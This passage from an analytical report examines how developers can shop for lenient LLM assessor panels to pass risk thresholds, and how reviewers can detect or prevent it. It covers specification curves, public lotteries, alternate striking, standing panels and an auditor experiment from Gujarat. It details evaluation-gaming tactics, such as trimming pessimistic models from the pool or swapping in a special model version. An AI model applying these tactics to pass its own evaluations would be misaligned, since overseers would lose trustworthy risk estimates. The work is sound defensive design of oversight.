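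They also dispute whether the practice was secret. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* described anonymous testing of unreleased models. But in its reply, Arena promised that a future policy would explicitly state that companies may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier wording was unclear. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, now states that they may. Companies still receive the results privately and can withdraw an unreleased model during testing. If they later release a model tested this way, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

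New votes remove the part of the gain that came from luck, but not the part that came from real differences between the variants. Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is good. That defence is partly reasonable for a leaderboard, although a variant can please voters without being better at anything else. It doesn't work for a risk panel. A registered run also collects fresh answers and so removes the luck of a trial run, but the difference that remains is the chosen assessors' leniency, which is the bias the reviewer is worried about.

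Meta's case also shows why the record has to identify the exact version. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested Llama 4 model was a version customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). A developer could similarly register a model by its public name but run a special version that gives lower estimates.

### What a reviewer can check

Four questions help a reviewer to estimate how much the chooser knew.

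| Question | What the answer can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Did the material exist before registration? | If it didn't, nobody could have run the exact question in advance | That the chooser knew nothing, because a draft or an older case may predict the answers |
| Did the chooser register several plans? | A second panel with no published result suggests shopping between panels | That there was only one plan, because the chooser could have used another registry or another name |
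| Are obvious models missing without a reason? | An unexplained gap may be a sign of selection | How the chooser picked the prompt, or what it knew about the missing models |
| Did the chooser declare all earlier runs? | How closely the choice of panel followed the trial answers | That the list is complete |

The date of the material is the most useful fact, because the chooser can arrange it in advance and outsiders can sometimes verify it. An overseer could require the developer to register its panel before anyone writes the final description of the safeguards, or before the system finishes training. The developer would then have to rely on similar material when choosing the panel. But if the developer writes the description, it could adjust the text after registration until the panel gives a low estimate. Somebody else should write the description, or the record should specify what the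 description must contain.

A reviewer looking for other plans needs to search the likely registries by both organisation and system. Yamada points out that overissuing is hard for reviewers and editors to discover if they don't know a researcher's full registration history. A single compulsory registry would help, as would a rule that a panel counts only if the developer named the system and the decision it was for. Several registrations aren't always suspicious, since a developer may need to correct an error or replace a retired model. The reviewer should ask whether the developer had seen any results before making the change.

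A developer may have an innocent reason for leaving a model off the panel, such as its price or a rule against sending it confidential documents. The reviewer can check whether the developer applied the same reason to every model. Price doesn't explain the omission if the developer registered a more expensive model. Even a panel with every leading model is only weak evidence against shopping, because the developer may have tried different prompts and registered those that gave favorable results.

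A useful declaration of earlier runs lists each run's date, assessor, material and answer, including runs made while drafting the prompt. The reviewer can then compare the trial answers of the chosen models with those of the rejected ones. The reviewer can use providers' billing records to confirm that the declared runs took place, but not to rule out others, because the developer may have used a contractor's account or run open-weight models on its own machines. A developer that makes its own models may control all the records of their use.

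A signed declaration is still worth having. A developer that runs private trials and says nothing may otherwise break no rule, but if it has to sign a declaration, it can hide the trials only by lying in writing, and a single employee or invoice could expose the lie. This removes much of the advantage that Yamada saw in abusing registration over inventing data.

If the material existed before registration and no outsider can confirm the declaration, it is safer to assume that the developer had seen the answers. This is unfair to some honest developers, but they can avoid it by registering earlier.

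## Reporting the results of all plausible panels

A reviewer who can't establish what the developer knew can still find out how much the choice of panel mattered by running a multiverse analysis of all the plausible panels and showing where the registered panel falls among the results.

### The procedure

1. The reviewer lists the models, prompts, panel sizes and rules that count as plausible, and registers the list before seeing any answers.
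2. Each assessor on the list answers the registered question, ideally several times, with the same documents. The reviewer stores every output, including refusals.
3. A program calculates the result of every panel under every rule from the stored answers.
4. The reviewer plots the results in order of size, with the choices behind each one.
5. The reviewer marks the registered panel and reports the share of panels with a result at least as favourable to the developer.

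Each assessor needs to run only once, because a panel's result is calculated from its members' answers. Separately running every set of five models with a shared prompt would take 6,336 × 5 = 31,680 runs, 330 times as many as running each of the 96 assessors once. Even with ten answers from each assessor, 960 calls are enough to calculate the results of all 19,008 panels with a shared prompt and the 78 million with mixed prompts.

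If the arithmetic for every panel takes too long, the reviewer can draw a few thousand panels at random, as *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) suggests for large sets of analyses. If the true share is 2%, an estimate from 5,000 panels should be within about 0.4 percentage points of it. The sample would probably miss the most extreme panels, but when the rule is the mean, the reviewer can find those by sorting the answers.

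Ideally, whoever writes the list shouldn't have access to the answers. For this reason, Balaji and colleagues designed their software for inspecting large collections of analyses to show where the analyses diverge, but not how any single option would change the outcome.

The registered panel should appear on the plot twice, once with its published result and once with the result from the stored answers. If the two results differ by more than run-to-run variation can explain, the developer may have used a different version of a model.

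### Where the registered panel falls

Suppose the developer registers the mean of the five models that answered 6, 8, 9, 12 and 14% in the invented pool. The mean is 9.8%, so the developer passes. Only 16 of the 792 possible panels (2.0%) have a mean of 9.8% or lower, although this panel looks respectable because it leaves out the most lenient model.

This percentage depends heavily on which models are in the pool.

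| Models left out of the pool | Mean of the pool | Possible panels | Panels with a mean of 9.8% or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 792 | 16 (2.0%) |
| The highest | 14.8% | 462 | 16 (3.5%) |
| The two highest | 13.3% | 252 | 16 (6.3%) |
| The three highest | 12.0% | 126 | 16 (12.7%) |
| The four highest | 10.8% | 56 | 15 (26.8%) |

If the developer persuades the reviewer that the three models with the highest answers don't belong in the pool, the same panel moves from the lowest 2% of panels to the lowest 13%, which nobody would find suspicious. The panel and the answers haven't changed, but the developer has used the choice of pool to hide its choice of panel. A reviewer should therefore publish the percentages for both the full and trimmed pools, with the reason for each exclusion.

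Even the trimmed pool doesn't fully support the developer's case, because 110 of its 126 panels would still put the risk at 10% or more. The reviewer needs to report both the registered panel's position among the plausible panels, which is evidence about whether someone selected it, and the share of panels on each side of the threshold, which shows how much the verdict depends on the selection.

A low percentage doesn't prove steering. Someone who reviews 50 panels, all drawn honestly by lot, should expect to find about one in the lowest 2%. A developer may also have picked five well-known models for good reasons and been lucky. An ordinary position doesn't prove that the developer chose blindly, either. If the threshold were 15%, roughly 30% of the panels in the full pool would pass, so an informed developer could pick a passing panel that didn't stand out.

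### The specification curve

The plot in the fourth step is a specification curve. Its upper part shows the results from lowest to highest, and its lower part marks the choices behind each result. Simonsohn and colleagues demonstrated it on a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take those storms less seriously. They identified five decisions, such as which storms to exclude as outliers, and combined the reasonable options into 1,728 analyses. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. All but 24 estimates had the predicted sign, though only 37 were statistically significant.

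The lower part of a curve for the invented pool would show which models make a pass possible. The model that answered 4% is on 15 of the 16 passing panels, the model that answered 12% is on 10, and the three models with the highest answers are on none.

With thousands of panels, the lower part of a specification curve becomes unreadable. Linde and colleagues redrew the hurricane curve with all 1,728 analyses and found it nearly impossible to connect a result with the choices behind it. *Visualizing vastness* (Krähmer and Young, 2026) proposes a "multiverse plot", which groups similar results together and shades each group by how often it uses each option. Linde and colleagues instead prune a decision tree until only the most influential choices remain.

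For panels that report a mean, a short table comparing the average result of panels with and without each model may be enough. In the invented pool, panels with the model that answered 41% average 20.1%, and those without it average 14.8%. Panels with the model that answered 4% average 15.3%, and those without it average 18.2%. Leaving out the most pessimistic model therefore lowers the average more than including the most lenient one, so the reviewer should ask the developer about that exclusion first.

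### The joint test and overlapping panels

Simonsohn and colleagues also test whether the results as a whole are more extreme than chance would produce. For the hurricanes, they shuffled the names among the storms, so that any link between names and deaths was accidental, and ran all 1,728 analyses on the shuffled data. They did this 500 times. In the real data, 37 analyses were significant. At least that many were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets, which gives a p-value of 0.85. The 37 significant results are therefore no evidence that the names matter.

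Shuffling is necessary because the analyses overlap. The method's second demonstration used an experiment in which researchers sent employers fictitious résumés. Applicants with distinctively Black names received fewer calls in all 90 analyses. If the analyses were independent, such agreement would almost never occur by chance, but it had a p-value of 0.125 because shuffled data also often gave 90 results with the same sign. The number of significant results, 85 of 90, was much stronger evidence, with a p-value below 0.002.

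Panels overlap at least as much. Two randomly drawn panels of five from a pool of 12 share two models on average. All 792 results come from the same 12 answers, so "776 of 792 panels failed the developer" is weaker evidence than it may sound.

The joint test also works when the individual analyses are faulty. *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) reports a simulation in which five regressions each showed a false effect more than 40% of the time because the data violated their assumptions. The joint test on the same five regressions did so about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate.

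A reviewer could use a test of this kind when the panels compare two systems over many prompts. For each prompt, the reviewer tosses a coin and, on tails, swaps the two systems' names in every assessor's stored verdict. The reviewer then recalculates all the panels, repeats the whole procedure several hundred times, and counts how often the shuffled results favour one system at least as strongly as the real ones. Swapping the names for all assessors at once preserves the agreement among them, and the test needs no new calls to the models. But a significant result would show only that the assessors tend to prefer one system, which might be because they share a bias towards its style.

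The test doesn't work for the developer's risk estimate, because that estimate is a single answer to a single question and there is nothing to shuffle. The closest substitute is the 2.0% calculated above, which is an exact p-value for the hypothesis that the developer drew its panel at random from the full pool, however much the panels overlap. No developer claims to have chosen at random, so rejecting that hypothesis is little evidence of how it did choose.

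Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, raise a similar concern about the p-value for a whole curve. They ask whether its null hypothesis is sensible and whether it matches how researchers will read the result. Gelman helped propose multiverse analysis.

### What AI agents found in ten published studies

With AI agents, listing the alternatives and running them takes much less work. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, applied a team of agents to ten studies from a leading management journal. One agent listed the possible choices in each study, and another rated every option as valid, questionable or invalid before there were any results. A third ran the remaining combinations, and a fourth checked the code.

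The agents proposed 1,857 options. The rating agent accepted 952 as valid, marked 624 as questionable and rejected 281. The final analyses produced 1,755 estimates. They cost $28 to $96 per study and took two to five hours of active computing time.

Gao and Xiao report how often each study's published conclusion "survives", meaning that an estimate has the published sign and is statistically significant by the test the rating agent chose in advance. In two studies it never did. The highest survival rate was 78% of analyses, for one of the two outcomes in a study of a change over time. The direction of the effect was usually more stable than its significance. In one study, 95% of the estimates had the published sign but only 3% were also significant.

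The ten studies weren't a random sample of the journal, because Gao and Xiao picked five deliberately or while they were still building the system. The survival rates also depend on the judgement of the rating agent, which rated the original authors' main choice as invalid in three of the studies. An agent that reviewed risk panels could likewise exclude the registered panel from the plausible ones, so a person should check any such decision.

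One of the ten studies also shows why survival and the joint test can't replace each other. All 216 of its estimates had the published sign. Only 30% survived individually, but the joint test on the whole set was significant (p = 0.035).

AI agents may also leave out alternatives that people would consider. In a pilot experiment, Gao and Xiao had 150 Claude agents independently analyse the same stock market data. All 150 estimated a trend by the same basic method, and none used an approach that 58% of human teams had used on similar questions. The wording of the task may have encouraged this. The agents' choices also depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose one type of measure, while every Opus agent chose another. A reviewer who asks only one model to list the plausible panels will probably get a narrow list, and should have at least one other model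 and a person add to it.

### Who writes the list

The reviewer's list is as open to selection as the panel was. In the blog post *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, Jessica Hullman (2026) sees no reason to expect people to agree on a whole multiverse more easily than on a single analysis. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that disagreed over a specification curve. The first team ran one on three data sets about teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology, and concluded that any association was small. The second team disputed some of the choices, ran its own curve on the same data and found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being.

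Registering the list protects only against changes made after the answers are in. Simonsohn and colleagues concede that different experts will draw up different lists and that no algorithm can settle which is right, but they argue that a published family of analyses is still harder to manipulate undetected than a single analysis. This seems true of panels too. In the invented pool, the developer has to justify leaving out three named models, all of which gave high answers, to get its result past the reviewer.

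Rival lists can also settle some disputes. Four published critiques of the hurricane paper objected to its treatment of outliers or of the storms' damage. Simonsohn and colleagues found that readers didn't have to take sides, because even if they accepted the paper's treatment of both, changing almost any other arbitrary choice made the effect lose significance. The developer and a critic could likewise each publish a list. The registered panel looks more unusual on one list than on the other, but most panels on each list, the developer's with nine models and the critic's with 12, put the risk above 10%.

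If other organisations have registered panels for similar decisions, the reviewer can start from those panels. Rohrer and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes take a set of alternatives from earlier studies, but that often no such set exists. There is probably no such set for AI risk panels yet.

### Weak alternatives

Adding poor assessors to the pool can move the registered panel's apparent position in either direction. Under the median rule, 15% of the panels in the invented pool pass the developer. If a critic adds three weak models that all answer above 10%, the share falls to 8%. If the developer instead adds three that all answer below 10%, it rises to 43%.

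Removing unjustified alternatives can change the conclusion of a real multiverse too. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) re-examined three well-known multiverses, keeping only the analyses that fitted stated assumptions about what causes what. One result still looked fragile. In another case, the instability came from analyses that the assumptions ruled out. In the third, the original verdict of fragility was reversed. Linde and colleagues report that when a critic filtered the disputed political science multiverse of 3.6 billion combinations, the remaining estimates were also more stable.

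The mix of alternatives can mislead even when each one is defensible. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examined attempts to identify the parts of a language model that produce a given behaviour. Pairs of analyses disagreed 73% of the time, compared with 68% for randomly selected parts, so the real method seemed worse than chance. But the collections of parts varied greatly in size. When the comparison held size constant, pairs disagreed 27% of the time with the real method and 42% with random selection.

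Panels of different sizes create the same problem, because the results of larger panels vary less. In the invented pool, 20 of the 220 three-member panels (9%) have a mean below 10%. If the reviewer combines panels of three, five and seven, only 37 of the 1,804 panels (2%) do, so an ordinary three-member panel would look suspicious. The reviewer should compare a registered panel with others of the same size and rule, and show the remaining sizes and rules separately.

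### Why the middle of the spread isn't the answer

A result may be common only because many of the analyses are similar. Someone who sees 792 results, most of them near 17%, will still naturally take 17% as the best estimate of the risk. Rohrer and colleagues call this the "illusion of probability", a term from earlier work on how to display multiverses.

Suppose describing the safeguards in the prompt lowers every model's answer by 3 points. The average over all panels then falls by 0.75 points if two of the eight prompts on the list describe them, and by 2.25 points if six do. The reviewer would have lowered the estimate by writing more prompts that describe the safeguards, without learning anything about the developer's system.

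The alternative is to treat every result from a justified panel as possible, however rare. For five-member panels that report a mean, the risk could then be anywhere from 7.8% to 27.2%. This is more cautious, but it gives a single unusual panel as much influence as hundreds of others. Rohrer and colleagues find that readers and authors rarely want such an inconclusive answer. Even this range can exclude the true risk, because all the models may share an error.

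Most defenders of the method reply that its purpose is to find the choices on which a conclusion depends, not to estimate the answer. In *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, Cassee and Feldt (2025) applied it to a study Cassee had co-written on how automated testing affects code review. They varied nine decisions, each of which could change the outcome. Only six of the resulting 3,072 analyses reproduced the published results. Cassee and Feldt ask researchers to justify each decision or check the plausible alternatives, and they don't present the most common result as the correct one.

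Hullman similarly warns against using a multiverse to avoid hard decisions. If the reviewer finds that the developer's verdict depends on excluding three models, running more panels won't settle whether those models belong in the pool. The reviewer has to look at the models' reasoning, test them on questions with known answers, or ask someone who understands the system's security whether their high estimates are reasonable.

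## Taking the choice of panel away from the interested party

An overseer can limit steering in advance instead of looking for signs of it after the developer has chosen a panel. It can run every assessor in the pool, draw a panel by lot, or let the developer and a critic take turns striking models off the list until five remain. The table shows these remedies applied to the invented pool of 12 estimates, with the mean as the aggregation rule.

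| Who decides | Estimated risk | Chance of a result below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The developer picks one assessor | 4.0% | Certain |
| The developer picks five | 7.8% | Certain |
| Both sides strike, developer first, but the critic doesn't know the answers | 10.1% on average | 49% |
| Both sides strike, developer first, and both know the answers | 13.6% | None |
| Both sides strike, critic first, and both know the answers | 16.2% | None |
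| A lottery picks five | 17.0% on average | 2.0% |
| Nobody, because all 12 take part | 17.0% | None |

### Using every assessor in the pool

If all 12 models take part, the developer can't choose only the ones it knows to be lenient. Running 12 models instead of five also costs very little. This is probably the best remedy where the overseer can afford it.

Taking the choice of models away from the interested party doesn't fix the prompt, and the prompt can lower every model's answer at once. The overseer should therefore either run the models with all eight prompts on the list or write its own.

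The estimate also depends on how the overseer counts near-copies of a model. Suppose the four lowest answers, 4, 6, 8 and 9%, come from four versions of one company's model. If the overseer averages those four first and counts them as a single answer, the estimate rises from 17.0% to 20.4%. Both ways of counting are defensible, so the record has to show which one applies.

Sometimes the overseer can't use the whole pool. A description of security safeguards may be too sensitive to send to a dozen companies, for example. The overseer then needs a smaller panel and a way to choose one.

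### Drawing the panel by lot

For a public draw, the order of events is crucial:

1. The overseer publishes a numbered list of the eligible assessors, the aggregation rule and a formula that turns a random number into five names from the list.
2. It names a future event that will supply the random number, such as a national lottery on a stated date.
3. After the lottery, anyone can apply the formula and check which five assessors it selects.
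4. The overseer runs those five and publishes the result.

Even if the developer has run private trials on all 12 models and knows exactly which 16 of the 792 possible panels would pass it, it can't predict or influence which panel the lottery selects. In the shift formula, r is therefore zero however many trials the developer has run. This depends on fixing the list before the lottery, since otherwise the developer could put lenient models in the winning positions.

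An AI model shouldn't draw the panel. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) found that models told to select at random often chose predictably or selected hardly anything, but closely followed a random number that someone else supplied.

The draw must also be final. If the developer can withdraw its application and ask for another draw, its chance of passing at least once in ten draws is 18% under the mean and 81% under the median.

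Drawing the panel at random adds noise, which can hurt an honest developer. Suppose every answer in the pool were half as large. The pool's mean would be 8.5%, so the developer would pass if all 12 models took part, but 172 of the 792 possible five-model panels (22%) would put the risk above 10%. Drawing nine models instead of five reduces the standard deviation of the panel means from 3.7 points to 1.8. The overseer could also register a rule to run the whole pool if the drawn panel's result is close to the threshold.

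A draw gives the same result on average as the whole pool, so an overseer who can run every model has no reason to add this noise. Neither remedy stops the developer from rewording its documents until the models' answers fall.

### Letting both sides strike models

In alternate striking, two opposing parties take turns removing names from a list. Employers and unions in the United States often choose an arbitrator this way. Reducing 12 models to five takes seven strikes, so the party that goes first gets one more than the other.

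If both sides know the answers and the developer strikes first, it removes the models that answered 41, 30, 25 and 22%, and the critic removes those that answered 4, 6 and 8%. The remaining five answered 9, 12, 14, 15 and 18%, with a mean of 13.6%. If the critic strikes first, it can also remove the model that answered 9%, but the developer can no longer remove the one that answered 22%, and the mean is 16.2%. Striking first therefore moves the mean by 2.6 points. Stopping at six models instead of five gives each side three strikes and a mean of 15.0%, whoever starts.

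This last figure is the mean of the pool without its three highest and three lowest answers. When both sides know every answer and care only about the result, the overseer could calculate the same figure without asking anyone to strike. Striking is more useful when the parties know other things about the models. For example, a critic might know that one model ignores attached documents.

Striking works badly when only one side has run trials. If the developer strikes first and always removes the highest remaining answer, while the critic strikes at random, the expected mean is 10.1% and the developer passes 49% of the time. If the critic secretly wants the developer to pass, the expected mean can fall to 7.8%. The overseer should therefore give both sides the same trial answers and not let the developer nominate its own critic.

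### Keeping one panel for many assessments

An overseer could also set up a standing panel that assesses every developer's systems for a year or more. A developer can't tailor the panel to a system built after the overseer chose the panel. Results are also easier to compare, because a panel that always answers 4 points too low still ranks two systems correctly.

A constant error is much more serious with a fixed threshold. Suppose the overseer assesses 20 systems, and the whole pool would put the risk of each at 12%. A standing panel that is 4 points more lenient than the pool estimates 8% every time, so all 20 systems pass. If the overseer instead draws a new panel for each system, and the results follow a bell curve with the standard deviation of 3.7 points calculated above, about six pass. That is still six too many, but the errors fall in both directions instead of always favouring developers.

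The overseer can check the panel for a constant bias by running the whole pool on every tenth system and comparing the pool's result with the panel's. It should also choose replacements for retired models at random, so that the developers, who by then know the panel well, can't argue for lenient successors. The developers can still use what they know to write documents that the panel rates favorably, which is a reason to change the panel from time to time.

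### Choosing assessors by their record

Instead of using a lottery, the overseer might prefer to select the assessors that do best on questions with known answers, but experiments suggest that the gain can be small. Baumann and colleagues found that choosing the model that agreed best with human labels reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion by only about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o, which was already the best choice in 49% of cases.

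Human labels sometimes worked better without a model. Baumann and colleagues found a false positive rate of about 10% when they used only 100 human labels, compared with 30% to 38% when they used models' labels, either alone or combined with human labels without a statistical correction.

Choosing a whole panel by its record also needs more known answers than choosing from a short list, because with many candidates one is more likely to win by luck. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, divide the human labels into three groups. The first ranks the judges, the second fits the rule that combines them, and the third compares the finished candidates. The possible loss from picking the wrong candidate grows with:

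√(ln C ÷ n)

Here C is the number of candidates and n is the number of labels in the third group. One of their comparisons had 21 candidates. To keep the same limit on the loss, an overseer would need about 2.2 times as many labels to choose among 792 panels, and about six times as many to choose among 78 million.

Zhu and colleagues tested this kind of selection with seven judges. On LLMBar, which tests whether judges can recognise the answer that follows instructions, one of their methods had an average squared error of 0.211 with all seven. The best panel in hindsight would have reduced the error to 0.194, and selecting a panel using the labels reduced it to 0.203, about half as much.

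For the developer's risk estimate, there may be no known answers. Even if 30 comparable systems had already run for a year, a true risk of 10% would have produced three incidents on average, and a risk of 17% about five. With a 10% risk, there would be at most one incident or at least five more than a third of the time, so it would hardly be possible to distinguish a good assessor from a lenient one using such a record. Separating the two rates by the usual standards (5% significance and 80% power) would take about 170 systems.

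An overseer could instead use related questions, such as whether known companies suffered a data breach, but somebody has to pick them. Suppose the 12 models differ only in how pessimistic they are, so each gives the same answer to every test question as it gives for the developer's system. The models with the smallest squared errors will then be those whose answers are closest to the share of test cases in which an incident occurred.

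Whoever chooses the test questions can steer the result as far as someone who chooses the panel directly. If incidents occurred in 5% of the test cases, the best five models are those that answered 4, 6, 8, 9 and 12%. Their mean is 7.8%, and they are the panel the developer would have picked. If incidents occurred in 25% of the cases, the best five are those that answered 15, 18, 22, 25 and 30%, and their mean is 22.0%.

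A record on known questions is still useful for excluding models that can't do the task. The overseer can set a minimum standard, then either use all the models that meet it or draw a panel from them.

### An experiment with environmental auditors

There is good evidence from outside AI that an interested party shouldn't choose its own assessor. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator.

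Auditors needed certification, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports, but plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, which suggests that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the existing system. For the other, they changed four things:

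- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, in visits known as back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more.

At the end of the second year, the engineers also checked plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but in the back-checks, 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just below the limit, between three-quarters of it and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-checks.

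Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new system, this fell by 23 percentage points, to about 5%. In response, plants cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with almost all of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

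The experiment can't show how much of this came from random assignment, because every plant in the second group got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues say the sample was too small to test the parts separately and that some parts probably wouldn't work alone. An auditor assigned at random might still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings. Back-checks would do little if a reputation for leniency still won auditors more work, and auditors could simply pocket a higher fee.

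Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to existing trends when the bonus began, but the date each plant started the bonus wasn't randomly assigned.

The experiment supports taking the choice away from developers, but much of its effect may not carry over to AI models. Auditors who worked under both systems reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new one, so much of the improvement seems to have come from auditors changing their behaviour rather than from plants getting different auditors. (After adjusting for the back-checks, this same-auditor comparison was less certain, with a p-value of 0.12.) An AI model doesn't answer differently because a lottery selected it or a central fund paid for the run, so random selection can prevent a developer from choosing lenient models but can't make those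 models less lenient.

The other parts of the package would still be useful. A company that sells AI assessments has the same incentive as a Gujarat auditor to become known for leniency, and central payment would weaken it. The overseer could do back-checks by rerunning a random sample of registered panels and asking human experts to review some of the answers. If it has results from many developers, it could also check whether estimates cluster just below 10%.

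### Who chooses the pool and runs the draw?

Under all these remedies, someone still has to define the pool, organise the draw and run the assessors. A critic might object that this moves the shopping from the panel to the pool, and that any rule for the pool will need another rule to govern it.

In the invented example, the developer can lower the estimate by 13.0 points if it picks one assessor and by 9.2 points if it picks a panel of five. If the overseer runs the whole pool but the developer persuades it to drop the three models with the highest answers, the estimate falls by 5.0 points, to 12.0%. The developer still fails, because it would have to get five models excluded to pass.

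A narrower pool also weakens the other remedies. When the overseer draws five models from the remaining nine, the developer's chance of passing rises from 2% to 13% under the mean, and from 15% to 36% under the median. If the two sides each strike two models from the nine, the chance under the mean is 11.6%.

The developer can also try to add lenient models. Adding three that each answer 5% lowers the whole pool's mean from 17.0% to 14.6%. If those three instead replace the three most pessimistic models, the mean falls to 10.25%, and the pool still has 12 members, so its size doesn't reveal the change. Adding a fourth 5% model lowers the mean to 9.8%, and the developer passes. The regress therefore shrinks only if the overseer restricts both exclusions and additions.

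These decisions require different amounts of trust. Anyone can check a public draw by applying the published formula to the lottery numbers, so the organiser needs hardly any discretion. The body that runs the models could alter or withhold an answer, but it can store the original outputs and let someone else rerun a sample. Choosing the pool takes more judgement and deserves the most scrutiny.

Independent bodies to do this work may be hard to find. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that cover how the parts of an AI system work together, found that most had no external, independent auditor. But more than 66% of these audits were only concepts or proposals, so the finding is better evidence about the designs researchers publish than about audits in practice.

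*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of auditors' conflicts of interest, limits on other services they sell to the companies they audit, and cooling-off periods for staff who move between the two. The same rules would suit a body that defines a pool. *Audit Cards* (2025) includes a checklist covering how an organisation found its auditors, what criteria it used and whether independent third parties took part in the selection. A registration could record the same details for AI assessors.

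### Rules that leave little choice

The overseer can reduce the need for judgement by defining the pool with a simple rule, such as every model above a certain score on a named public leaderboard on a set date. Suppose the pool must contain at least nine of the 12 models. Someone who can pick the models freely has 299 possible pools. Someone who can choose only a cut-off on one leaderboard has four, which are the top nine, ten, 11 or 12 models. If they can also choose among four leaderboards, they have at most 13 possible pools.

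The developer can use such a rule to remove the three most pessimistic models only if it finds a leaderboard that ranks them as the bottom three. If a model's score is unrelated to its pessimism, the chance that any one leaderboard does this is 1 in 220, and the chance that at least one of four does is less than 2%. The chance could be much higher if score and pessimism are related. If older models tend to score lower and also rate the developer's safeguards as less reliable, a cut-off that looks neutral will remove the most pessimistic ones.

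The rule can also be bent in other ways:

- The developer may argue for a date just before a pessimistic model appears on the leaderboard.
- It may propose a cut-off just above the score of a model it wants to exclude.
- A company can release several versions of a lenient model that all pass the cut-off.
- A company can raise its model's score by testing many variants privately.

The overseer can counter the first two by setting one rule for all developers before it receives any particular application. It can counter the third by admitting only one model per company, and it should leave out the developer's own models. The fourth is harder to prevent, but requiring a good score on two unrelated leaderboards would make it more difficult.

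A reviewer can then check how much the cut-off matters by moving it up or down by one model. In the invented pool, dropping a single model changes the mean by at most 2.2 points, which happens when the model that answered 41% is removed. The developer would still fail with an estimate of 17.0%, but with an estimate of 9% or 11% the result would depend on where the overseer had set the cut-off.
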